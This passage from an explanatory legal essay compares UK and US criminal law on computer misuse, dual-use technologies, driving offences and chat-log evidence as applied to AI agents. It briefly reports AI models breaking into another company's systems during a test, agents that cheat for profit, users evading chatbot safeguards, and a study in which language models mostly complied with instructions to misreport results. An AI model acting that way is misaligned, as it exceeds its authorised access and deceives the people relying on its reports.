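| 2 | Committing the section 1 offence as a step towards a serious crime | Also intent to commit or assist that crime | 5 years |
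| 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that it is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer, program or data | 10 years |
| 3ZA | Causing, or creating a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about the damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
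| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for offences under sections 1, 3 or 3ZA | Intent, or for some suppliers a belief that such use is likely | 2 years |

Nobody can commit the section 3 offence by accident. Parliament has protected defendants more than Congress has here, because David could not be convicted under section 3 when he had not thought about the risk. He could still be guilty under section 1 if he knowingly tried to get in without permission, whether or not anything broke.

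In other respects the British law is harsher. Section 3 does not require access, so Carol could not defend herself by showing that her agent never got past the login page. She would have to argue that she did not know the flood of attempts was unauthorised. A court would probably reject that argument quickly, because in *DPP v Lennon* (2006) the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive emails did not extend to a barrage meant to overwhelm its server. Section 3 also sets the same ten-year maximum sentence for intent and recklessness, leaving the judge to distinguish Anna from Carol at sentencing.

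Section 3 also does not require any impairment to result. Frank, who ignored the same warning as Carol but happened not to damage the server, is as guilty as she is. He would not be guilty of the American offence of reckless damage, because there was no damage. Parliament took the same approach to grave harm in section 3ZA, under which creating a significant risk of it is enough. Disrupting health services counts as harm to human welfare, so an attack on a large hospital could bring up to 14 years in prison, or life if it caused or seriously risked death, illness or injury on a serious scale.

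Emma would again be innocent. Section 1 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so it may not cover someone who negligently or even recklessly releases an agent that breaks in by itself. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies this gap and was written after AI models broke into another company's systems during a test. Parliament would need a new offence to cover that conduct. An offence of recklessly releasing such an agent would fit the existing pattern, but a no-fault offence would depart from it sharply.

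### Tools for hacking

Section 3A applies before any attack takes place. Parliament created it in the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, and the *Serious Crime Act 2015* extended it to people who obtain a tool for their own use. An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so the section covers malicious code that a chatbot writes on request. Guilt for obtaining a tool depends on what the person intends to do with it, so a user who obtains a password-stealing program to use on a stranger is guilty as soon as he has it, while a student who obtains the same program to learn how it works is not.

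The rule for suppliers is looser because it doesn't require them to want a crime to happen. A person commits an offence by supplying an article in the belief that it is "likely" to be used for one of the listed crimes. This works reasonably well for someone who sells a hacking program to a customer with an obvious grudge. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose coding agent with millions of users, because its supplier can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it. If "likely" covered any use by anyone, the supplier of almost every popular programming tool would risk prosecution. A court could avoid this by asking whether the particular customer was likely to commit a crime, or whether crime was a likely use of the tool rather than a rare one.

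British researchers' more immediate complaint is that the Act has no defence for good-faith work. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament cited a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat-intelligence researchers worried about accidentally breaking the law. The figure comes from a body campaigning for reform and doesn't measure prosecutions. The Record describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

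The government has accepted that researchers need firmer protection. In December 2025, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*, the security minister Dan Jarvis announced that it was considering a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities. The King's Speech of May 2026 promised to reform the Act through a National Security Bill. Campaigners want the defence to also cover threat intelligence work, which can involve entering a criminal's own systems. Critics have called the proposed protection too limited.

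## How does criminal law treat guns, cars, chemicals and other dual-use things?

Criminal law varies widely in how it treats dual-use technologies, which have substantial lawful uses but can also serve serious wrongdoing. A careful driver who kills a pedestrian usually commits no crime, while an American who knowingly possesses smallpox virus without government authority faces at least 25 years in prison, even if they never use it. Where AI tools belong in this range depends on how much of their use is lawful, whether users need a licence, whether investigators can trace misuse, and how bad the worst misuse could be.

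### Guns and grenades

The leading American case on possessing a dangerous object is the Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police and federal agents searched Harold Staples's home and found an AR-15, the civilian version of the army's M-16 rifle. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but someone had altered this one with military parts, and it fired several shots per pull when agents tested it. That made it legally a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered one is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

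Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and often jammed even when firing single shots. He asked the judge to tell the jury that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. The judge refused and told the jurors it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. They convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

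The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two. The statute mentions no mental state, and government lawyers argued that it created a public-welfare offence, as in *Balint*, the drug-sellers' case. They said all guns are dangerous, so owners should expect strict rules and find out what they are. Justice Thomas replied that people can own a dangerous thing in complete innocence if it is common enough. About half of American homes contained a gun, and in most states buying a rifle would no more alert the buyer to special rules than buying a car. Wear can turn some semi-automatic rifles into automatics with no outward sign. On the government's reading, someone who inherited a rifle and left it untouched in the attic could go to prison for ten years.

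Thomas's other main reason was the length of that sentence. The early public-welfare offences mostly carried fines or short jail terms, and he thought Congress was unlikely to have intended a long sentence for people who knew only that they were doing something traditionally lawful. He called the holding narrow and noted that Congress could still explicitly remove the knowledge requirement.

The Court had interpreted the same section differently for hand grenades in *United States v. Freed* (1971). It held that prosecutors did not have to prove specific intent or show that the defendants knew their grenades were unregistered. Hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that having a grenade is not an innocent act. The defendants in *Freed* knew they had grenades, whereas Staples said he did not know what kind of weapon he had. Under both decisions, a person who knows exactly what they own is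 guilty even if they wrongly assume that somebody has registered it. In *Freed*, only a lawful maker or importer could register a grenade, so a recipient could obey the law only by refusing it, which is a small burden.

Other weapons fall between a rifle and a grenade. In a Justice Department memorandum, *Application of Staples v. United States*, Keeney (1996) told federal prosecutors that appeals courts disagreed about whether the knowledge requirement applied to every weapon covered by the National Firearms Act.

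Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Staples*, objected to comparing the defendant's gun with the guns in half of American homes, which were mostly not semi-automatics. Semi-automatics made up only about 15% of the country's guns, he noted, and the jury had found the defendant's gun dangerous enough to put its owner on notice. Justice Thomas answered that nearly any semi-automatic can be converted, so the category of "readily convertible" weapons had no clear boundary.

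A court would have to make a similar choice about AI. If it considered chatbots and coding agents in general, it would find that almost all use is lawful, probably more so than with guns. If it considered only models that someone has altered to remove their safeguards, it might find that a much smaller share of use is lawful. Suppose Congress banned possession of these altered models without mentioning a mental state. A user who downloaded one believing it was an ordinary model would be in the position Staples claimed to be in. The Court's reasoning should protect that user, since an altered model may look just like the original. It would not protect a user who knew about the alteration but had never heard of the ban.

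### Burglary tools, drug ingredients and lessons in explosives

Crowbars have too many honest uses to ban, so legislatures punish people who have one for a criminal purpose. In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of three years, to carry any article away from home for use in a burglary or theft. New York's penal law makes it a crime to possess tools designed, adapted or commonly used for breaking in, if the circumstances show that the holder intends to use them that way or knows that someone else intends to.

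Parliament applied this approach to software in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can go to prison for up to five years for possessing any article for use in fraud, including a program or electronic data. A man who has a chatbot write a fake message from a bank and saves it to send to pensioners is therefore guilty before he sends anything, while a bank employee who saves the same message for staff training is not guilty. The British offence of obtaining hacking tools works similarly.

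This approach suits general-purpose AI because it leaves the tool unrestricted and depends on what a user meant to do with a particular output. It also lets police step in before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that a saved file reveals less about intent than a crowbar in a stranger's garden at night, so prosecutors may have little evidence of purpose.

Congress has accepted a lower mental element for the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* makes it a crime to possess a listed chemical with intent to make a controlled drug, or to possess or distribute one "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that it will be used for that purpose. Both offences carry up to 20 years in prison for chemicals on the stricter of two lists and up to 10 for the others. The U.S. Code uses the same phrase for equipment such as tablet presses.

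Read literally, "reasonable cause to believe" would cover a trader who failed to draw an obvious conclusion, which is a form of negligence. Federal appeals courts disagree on how literally to read it. The Tenth Circuit has required close to actual knowledge, while the Ninth Circuit asks whether the facts the defendant knew would have led a reasonable person to the conclusion. The Tenth Circuit's reading is easier to defend when the maximum sentence is 20 years. The British terrorist-funding law used against Sally Lane and John Letts goes further than either reading, because it requires only reasonable cause to suspect.

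Even on the looser American reading, prosecutors must connect the suspicion to the particular chemicals in the case, so the fact that some buyers make drugs is not enough. A similar rule could work for a freelancer who runs a coding agent for paying clients. If a client asks for a page that imitates a bank's login screen and forwards the passwords to a private address, the freelancer has reasonable cause to believe a crime will follow. The rule would work badly for someone who publishes a free program that thousands of strangers download, because the publisher knows nothing about any one of them.

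Congress requires a higher level of fault for instruction in making explosives. The U.S. Code prohibits teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits such instruction if the teacher knows, rather than reasonably suspects, that the particular person receiving it intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*.

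The difference is probably due to freedom of speech, which covers a chemistry lecture but not a barrel of chemicals. A mining instructor who had to worry about what a student might do later would teach less.

This offence is in some ways the closest analogy to AI misuse, because a chatbot mainly produces information. But it applies only to people who teach or distribute information. A user is guilty if they post a chatbot's answer on a forum hoping that a reader will use it to carry out an attack. They do not commit this offence just by asking for the answer, whatever they are planning, though they may be guilty of another crime once they start to act on it.

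Congress regulates explosives themselves mainly through licences and records. Dealers need a licence and must record each buyer's name, date of birth and intended use, which helps investigators trace a bomb without treating every buyer as a suspect. Anyone whose explosives are stolen must report the theft within 24 hours of discovering it. Manufacturers must add a detectable substance to plastic explosives. In 1970, Congress said it did not want to unduly burden law-abiding people who used explosives in mining, farming and industry.

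People do not need a licence to use AI tools. But where a company logs their requests, those logs provide better evidence than the form a dynamite buyer fills in, which records only the buyer's stated purpose.

### "Peaceful purposes" and a burned thumb

Hospitals and laboratories need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and tests, so a complete ban would lead to deaths. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022) allows up to life imprisonment for anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". Congress defined that phrase to include possession for any purpose other than protection, research or another peaceful use.

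In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence to the U.S. Code's ban on biological weapons. A person can be imprisoned for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to hurt anyone. A collector who keeps a large supply of a deadly toxin out of morbid curiosity could be guilty, because he has no peaceful purpose that reasonably justifies having it.

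A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of "type" and "quantity". Heavy use is normal, and a novelist and a fraudster can use the same subscription. The test might suit a much more specialised tool, such as a model trained only to write malicious software. Security researchers would still need the exception, since they study such models to build defences.

The chemical weapons statute has a similar exception, and the Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how badly a broad definition can go wrong. Carol Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors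 charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

The statute seemed to cover Bond. Congress had defined a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and had exempted only peaceful purposes and a few others, none of which included revenge. But the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that no ordinary speaker would call what she did an attack with a chemical weapon. Under the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought about poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

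He also relied on the division of power between Congress and the states. States normally punish local assaults, and Congress had not clearly indicated that it wanted to take over that role. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault, harassment or reckless endangerment. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* explains that the decision rests on what Congress intended, although three concurring Justices would have held that Congress had no power under the treaty to punish her at all. *Bond* would not stop a state legislature, or the British Parliament, from passing an equally broad law.

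The decision is still a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI offence. An exception for peaceful purposes protects the innocent but does not separate petty offenders from dangerous ones. If a legislature made it a crime to use an AI tool for any purpose that was not peaceful, a teenager who had a chatbot write a cruel poem about a classmate would commit the same offence as someone who used AI to attack a power grid. To distinguish them, the legislature would also need a scale of harm or a narrow definition of the uses it meant to punish.

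### Careless and dangerous driving

Britain's driving laws grade offences by fault. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The table shows the maximum sentences in England and Wales.

| | No injury | Serious injury | Death |
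|---|---|---|---|
| Careless driving | Unlimited fine | 2 years | 5 years |
| Dangerous driving | 2 years | 5 years | Life |

The maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving rose from 14 years to life in 2022. Someone who runs a person over in order to kill them is guilty of murder, a more serious offence than any in this table.

The driving offences depend on how badly a person drove and do not require proof of what they were thinking. Someone who never notices a red light can be guilty of dangerous driving, just like someone who sees it and speeds up. Parliament abolished the separate offence of reckless driving in 1991. If the law treated AI agents the same way, David would be liable if his supervision fell below the standard of a competent and careful user, even though he never thought about the risk.

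Five years in prison for a death caused by ordinary carelessness is hard to defend. As with Carol and Frank, luck may be the only difference between a driver who goes to prison and one who pays a fine. The best argument for the sentence is that drivers have been trained and tested, and know that a moment's inattention can kill. Someone who bought access to a coding agent last week has had no such training, and the agent is much less likely than a car to kill anyone.

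Drivers also have the Highway Code, an official guide to good driving. Either side can rely on a breach of its recommendations in court, though the breach is not automatically an offence. A government could publish a similar code for AI agents, with advice on limiting their access, testing them away from live systems and monitoring them while they work. Jurors could then judge a user against that advice instead of relying on hindsight. The code would be hard to keep current because agents change much faster than cars.

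### Where driving law is strict

Some driving offences require no proof of fault. A motorist who breaks the speed limit is guilty even if the speedometer was wrong. A person who drives without insurance is usually guilty even if they believed they were covered, though employees have a defence if they had no reason to know that their employer's vehicle was uninsured. Driving over the alcohol limit can bring six months in prison, and a driver is still guilty if somebody spiked their drink, though the court may spare them the usual driving ban.

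Most of these rules impose specific duties that a careful driver can nearly always meet. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to read a general duty to cause no harm into a driving offence. Michael Hughes was driving a camper van without insurance or a full licence when a man who had taken heroin veered across the road, hit the van and died. Hughes's driving was faultless. Prosecutors charged him with causing death while uninsured and unlicensed, which carried up to two years in prison, as it still does. The Court held that he was not guilty because the offence required something wrong with his driving to have contributed to the death, and not just his presence on the road.

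Emma could make a similar argument. Even if she had needed a licence for the agent and had forgotten to renew it, the lapse would not have caused the failure. A legislature could reasonably fine her for the lapse, but it would need another reason to punish her for the clinic's loss.

### How motor insurance pays victims

Drivers in Britain must carry insurance that has no limit for injury to other people and covers at least £1.2 million of damage to their property. If the driver has no insurance, or flees and cannot be found, the victim can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy. Law-abiding drivers therefore pay for much of this harm through their premiums.

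Drivers must carry insurance, but their liability still normally depends on fault. An injured pedestrian has to prove that the driver was negligent, and the insurance only ensures that there is money to pay. Parliament set a stricter rule for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer must pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

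The clinic would benefit from a similar scheme. Insurance would help if David had no money, and a fund like the Bureau could pay if nobody identified him. But only a rule like the one for self-driving cars would cover a loss caused by Emma, who was not negligent.

Motor insurance also depends on conditions that AI use lacks. Every car has a number plate, so police can find uninsured vehicles by checking plates against a database, and insurers have decades of claims from which to calculate premiums. Car accidents are also mostly independent of one another, whereas a single fault in a popular coding agent could damage thousands of systems in one night, which is harder to insure. Requiring insurance first from businesses that run agents on other people's systems would probably be more practical than requiring it from everyone with a chatbot account.

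### When legislatures ban possession

Congress found in 2004 that no private person or company had a legitimate reason to hold smallpox virus, atomic weapons or portable anti-aircraft missiles without explicit government authorisation. The U.S. Code therefore has no peaceful-purpose exception for smallpox, and only people acting for the Secretary of Health and Human Services or with the Secretary's authority may have it. Violations carry a minimum sentence of 25 years, or 30 if the offender uses the virus or threatens to use it, and life if anyone dies.

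This is among the harshest possession laws in the United States, but it is not a strict liability offence. Prosecutors do not have to prove a harmful purpose, but they must prove that the person possessed the virus "knowingly". A technician who picks up an unlabelled vial of smallpox while clearing out an old laboratory freezer, without knowing what it contains, has committed no crime under this section.

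Laboratories can register to possess other listed biological agents. A scientist who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. Congress also bars certain people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, from having these agents even for good reasons.

Truly strict elements tend to appear in duties surrounding a dangerous thing, such as registering it or storing it properly. For example, American law makes it an offence to store explosives in breach of the regulations. The statute specifies no mental state, and the maximum sentence is one year. A person who has explosives already knows that they are dangerous and can look up the rules. *Freed* is an uncomfortable exception to these light penalties because possessing an unregistered grenade could bring ten years in prison, though a person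 who knowingly holds a grenade has had plenty of warning.

The next table compares these technologies with general-purpose AI. The last column gives a rough idea of the worst harm one offender could do.

| | Lawful use | Licence for users | Traceability | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Nearly all | Yes | Number plates | Dozens of deaths |
| Guns in the US | Most | Varies by state and weapon | Serial numbers, some sales records | Dozens of deaths |
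| Explosives | Most | Federal licence or permit | Buyer records, detectable additives | Hundreds of deaths |
| Smallpox virus | Almost none outside official laboratories | Government authority only | Two official stores | A pandemic |
| General-purpose AI | Nearly all | No | Good for hosted models, poor for downloaded ones | Usually money or reputation, but possibly mass casualties |

Like cars, AI tools are mostly used lawfully, but they lack the licences and number plates that driving law relies on. The last column gives the best argument for treating them more severely than cars. If an AI system could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the worst harm it could cause would be closer to that of smallpox than a car.

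That would not justify a ban on possessing general-purpose AI, because Congress banned smallpox only after finding that private people had no good use for it. It also would not justify a strict-liability offence for ordinary users, because larger harm is not easier for them to foresee. It could justify restricting a particular model or set of instructions that was very dangerous and had almost no legitimate private use. The biological weapons laws already punish the person who makes or keeps the weapon, whether or not AI helped. To step in earlier, a legislature would have to define the forbidden model by features its users could recognise. Otherwise it would punish people who, like Staples by his own account, did not know what they had.

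## How can a user's state of mind be proved?

Harold Staples said he did not know that his rifle could fire automatically, and the jurors could not directly check what he knew. A jury would have the same difficulty with Anna, Ben, Carol and David, who each cost the clinic $200,000. Unless courts can distinguish their states of mind, penalties under a graded standard will be more or less random.

If a defendant admits nothing, prosecutors have to prove his state of mind from the circumstances. When a man insures a warehouse, moves his own furniture out and buys petrol on the day it burns down, a jury can infer that he meant to burn it. Jurors seem to recognise some mental states more easily than others. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen et al., 2011) tested whether people could apply the Model Penal Code's categories to short stories about harmful acts. Participants usually recognised purpose,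 negligence and blamelessness but often confused knowledge with recklessness. A jury might therefore mix up Ben, who was practically certain the system would fail, and Carol, who knew only that it might. A legislature can limit the effect of such mistakes by keeping the penalties for knowledge and recklessness fairly close.

### What chat logs add

People who use AI tools often leave a dated record of what they wanted, in their own words. If Ben told his agent that the clinic's site was bound to go down, prosecutors would have better evidence of knowledge than they usually get.

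In the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) counted 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. One involved a student in Missouri whom police suspected of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park. That night he had asked ChatGPT "what if" he had smashed up several cars, and whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty. The chat mainly helped to identify him, since damage to 17 cars was unlikely to be accidental.

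In a Florida case, the chats provided more evidence of intent. OpenAI reported a user who had spent months describing how he would kill his former girlfriend. He had also sent her anonymous texts, and police argued that the chats made his threats more credible. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

Chatbot logs can be evidence of what a person intended, but the trials over the Palisades fire suggest that Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, was too confident when he told the Post that a full exchange leaves "no guessing" about intent. The fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of starting a brush fire that flared up again a week later. They did not allege that he used AI to do it, but according to *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State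 of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), the lead investigator reviewed more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT, which he had used as a diary. Judge Anne Hwang told the jury that the chats could be evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not of the arson itself.

That jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal. One juror thought the logs proved nothing and said she talked to the chatbot all the time herself, according to *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026). A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on two counts in November 2026. Prosecutors in the retrial relied on camera footage and on DNA from a lighter, according to *Palisades Fire Suspect Found Guilty of Starting Deadly Blaze After Retrial* (Yee, 2026).

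Some of the chats were weak evidence of Rinderknecht's state of mind at the time of the fire. The investigator testified that Rinderknecht had asked for the address of a company's chief executive and said he was going to kill him, but those prompts dated from the summer after the fire. Other chats were ambiguous. For example, Rinderknecht reportedly asked whether he could be responsible for a fire started by his dropped cigarette, which could be an honest worry or the beginning of an excuse.

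A log also identifies an account rather than a person, and a whole family may share one account. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may keep no log, so careful criminals will often leave less evidence than others.

### The novelist and the fraudster

A con man and a novelist writing about one may both ask a chatbot for a convincing message from a bank. If their prompts are identical, a court has to look for other evidence of each user's state of mind, which may include the novelist's draft chapter containing the message or a list of pensioners' phone numbers that the con man bought.

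Suppose 10,000 people make this request and 100 of them intend fraud. Based on the request alone, there is a 1% chance that a particular user is a fraudster. Suppose the chatbot refuses them all, and half of the fraudsters and a tenth of the others try again. That leaves 50 fraudsters and 990 others, so the chance that a user who persists is a fraudster is about 5%. If 40 of those fraudsters and two of the others have also bought lists of pensioners' numbers, the chance rises to about 95% for someone who has both persisted and bought the lists. These figures are invented, but they show why a suspicious prompt is a reason to look for other evidence and is rarely enough for a conviction.

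Persistence after a refusal shows that the user wanted the output, but not why, and AI tools sometimes refuse harmless requests. Jurors in the first Palisades trial heard that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked for pictures of a burning city and had cursed at the chatbot when it objected to the violence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). An angry artist might also repeat such a request and curse at the chatbot.

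Deliberately evading a safeguard is stronger evidence, especially if the user lied about their purpose, since the lie suggests they expected a refusal if they told the truth. Security researchers also evade safeguards, to find weaknesses in them, and can usually show this with a contract or a report to the developer. An offence of knowingly bypassing safeguards, like the one Krook proposes, would need an exception for them.

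Warnings are more useful for proving recklessness. Just Security describes the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or animals or got out of control about 30 times before, and people had advised her to muzzle them. The California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder without intending to kill if she was aware that she was endangering someone's life. The warnings were good evidence that she was aware of this.

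A chat log could show that a warning appeared on a user's screen, but not that the user read it. A reply such as "carry on anyway" would prove that the user had read it. A standard warning attached to every answer would be much weaker evidence, since most people stop reading warnings they see every time. Warnings are therefore more useful as evidence in court if developers issue them rarely and make them specific.

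### Who can read the chats?

American police generally need a warrant to search a phone unless its owner agrees, but Price says most people agree. The Missouri student agreed to a search. Police can also ask the AI company for a user's data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, though a tiny share of its users.

Defendants have tried to keep their chats out of court by claiming legal privilege. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under investigation for fraud and used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to work out possible defences. He later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these chats when they searched his home under a warrant. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

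Heppner relied on two protections. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that it did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the chats were not confidential. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to do so, so the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice. The second, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares for litigation. It did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff thought Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

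Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality is the most doubtful part of his ruling. He relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company pass data to third parties, including government regulators. Email providers reserve similar rights, yet courts routinely treat emails between clients and lawyers as confidential. He also cited a January 2026 ruling, in a copyright case against OpenAI, that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily share with a company that keeps them in the ordinary course of business.

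Other federal courts have been more protective of people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft her filings. The court held that the work-product doctrine covered her queries and the answers, according to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado extended the same protection to another self-represented litigant in *Morgan v. V2X*. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* says these courts asked whether the user was acting as their own advocate. Heppner, by contrast, had lawyers and used Claude without their direction.

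All three rulings concern chats about a legal dispute. Anna's prompts directing her agent at the clinic's page are different, because she wrote them to commit the offence, not to prepare a defence. Privilege would not cover them even if she had sent them to a lawyer, since it excludes communications made to further a crime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that chats with AI deserve protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer. A legislature could grant this but keep the same exception for crime, which would protect people like Heppner and still allow Anna's prompts to be used as evidence.

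### Requests that lead to no harm

Many users who ask for help with a crime never commit it. Panattoni (2025) notes in *Generative AI and criminal law* that using AI to support criminal activity is not an offence in itself, but suggests that courts could treat it as an aggravating factor. That makes sense when the tool let the offender do more harm, but less so when a fraudster only used a chatbot to correct his spelling.

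Criminal law distinguishes preparing for a crime from attempting it. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend the crime and do something "more than merely preparatory". English courts have sometimes set this threshold high. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered the boys' lavatory of a school carrying a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil.

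For an attempt, the Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include asking an "innocent agent" to carry out part of the crime. The drafters were thinking of a human dupe, but telling an AI agent to attack a particular clinic is very similar. On either test, a user who only asks a chatbot how such attacks work has probably not attempted one. A user who orders the attack may well be guilty even if the agent refuses or the server stays up, because the user has little left to do.

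An attempt normally requires intent, so this law does not cover every near miss. Anna would have been guilty of attempting to damage the clinic's system if it had stayed online. Frank, who ignored a warning but happened to cause no damage, would not be guilty of an attempt because he never meant to cause any.

For the gravest crimes, Parliament has also criminalised preparation. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act is a crime if the person intends to commit the act or help someone else commit it, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The conduct can be as ordinary as buying a map, so the case depends almost entirely on proof of intent, and a chat log could decide it. The court would need to read the whole log, because a novelist researching a bomb plot could ask some of the same questions as a terrorist.

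### Choosing not to know

Some users give an agent a goal and avoid finding out how the agent achieves it. If they suspect something illegal, a court may treat them as though they knew about it, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The leading American case on the doctrine, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), was a civil dispute.

SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The subsidiary then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He found no infringement, and the subsidiary supplied the fryers to companies that sold them in the United States. SEB sued the subsidiary for inducing those companies to infringe the patent.

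The Supreme Court held that SEB had to prove the subsidiary knew about the infringement, but that wilful blindness was enough. Justice Alito drew two requirements for wilful blindness from criminal cases. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Withholding information from the lawyer met the second requirement. Carol would not meet either, because she saw a risk and took it without trying to avoid learning anything. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not substitute one for the other.

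A marketing consultant is wilfully blind if he strongly suspects that his agent gets its customer lists by breaking into rivals' databases and switches off its activity reports so that he won't see. The case would be harder if he had left the reports on and never bothered to open them, because not reading them out of laziness isn't a deliberate action. Most people who don't understand how their agents work are not wilfully blind, because they don't suspect anything in particular.

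### Vague goals

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested how people instruct machines when they can earn money by cheating. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, some of the roughly 600 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

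| How participants reported | What they decided | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Which number to report | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | What the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Which examples the machine should learn from | About half |
| Through a goal | Where to set a dial between accuracy and profit | Fewer than one in six |

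A second experiment, with about 800 participants, let people choose whether to delegate and found a similar pattern. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents or language models. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly complied with instructions to be completely dishonest, while the human agents mostly refused, although they stood to gain by obeying. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls reduced cheating more than general appeals to honesty did. Those models are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the findings about the participants' own choices are more likely to still apply.

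The people who turned the dial towards profit never told the machine to lie. Some probably wanted it to cheat but preferred not to say so, and others may not have thought about what it would do. In court, they could all say they had only asked for profit. If a crime required purpose, prosecutors would have the least evidence against the users who gave the vaguest instructions, and those users cheated most in this experiment.

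The stakes were small, though, and cheating had no obvious victim. Participants may also have taken the profit setting as permission, since the researchers provided it. Real agents seldom give users a dial that runs from accuracy to profit.

A recklessness standard would cover some of these users, because prosecutors would have to prove only that the user was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the agent would cheat. If the agent had already lied to one customer and the user then told it to keep raising profits, the first lie would be good evidence that the user was aware of the risk.

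Recklessness would not cover someone who never thought about the risk, and it should not cover every vague instruction. A shopkeeper who asks an agent to increase sales takes some risk that it will exaggerate, but the risk may be justified if she checks the advertisements. Many crimes also require more than recklessness. English fraud law is a partial exception because, under the Fraud Act 2006, a statement can be false if the person making it knows that it "might be" untrue. Prosecutors must still prove that the person was dishonest and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

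### When the chatbot encourages the user

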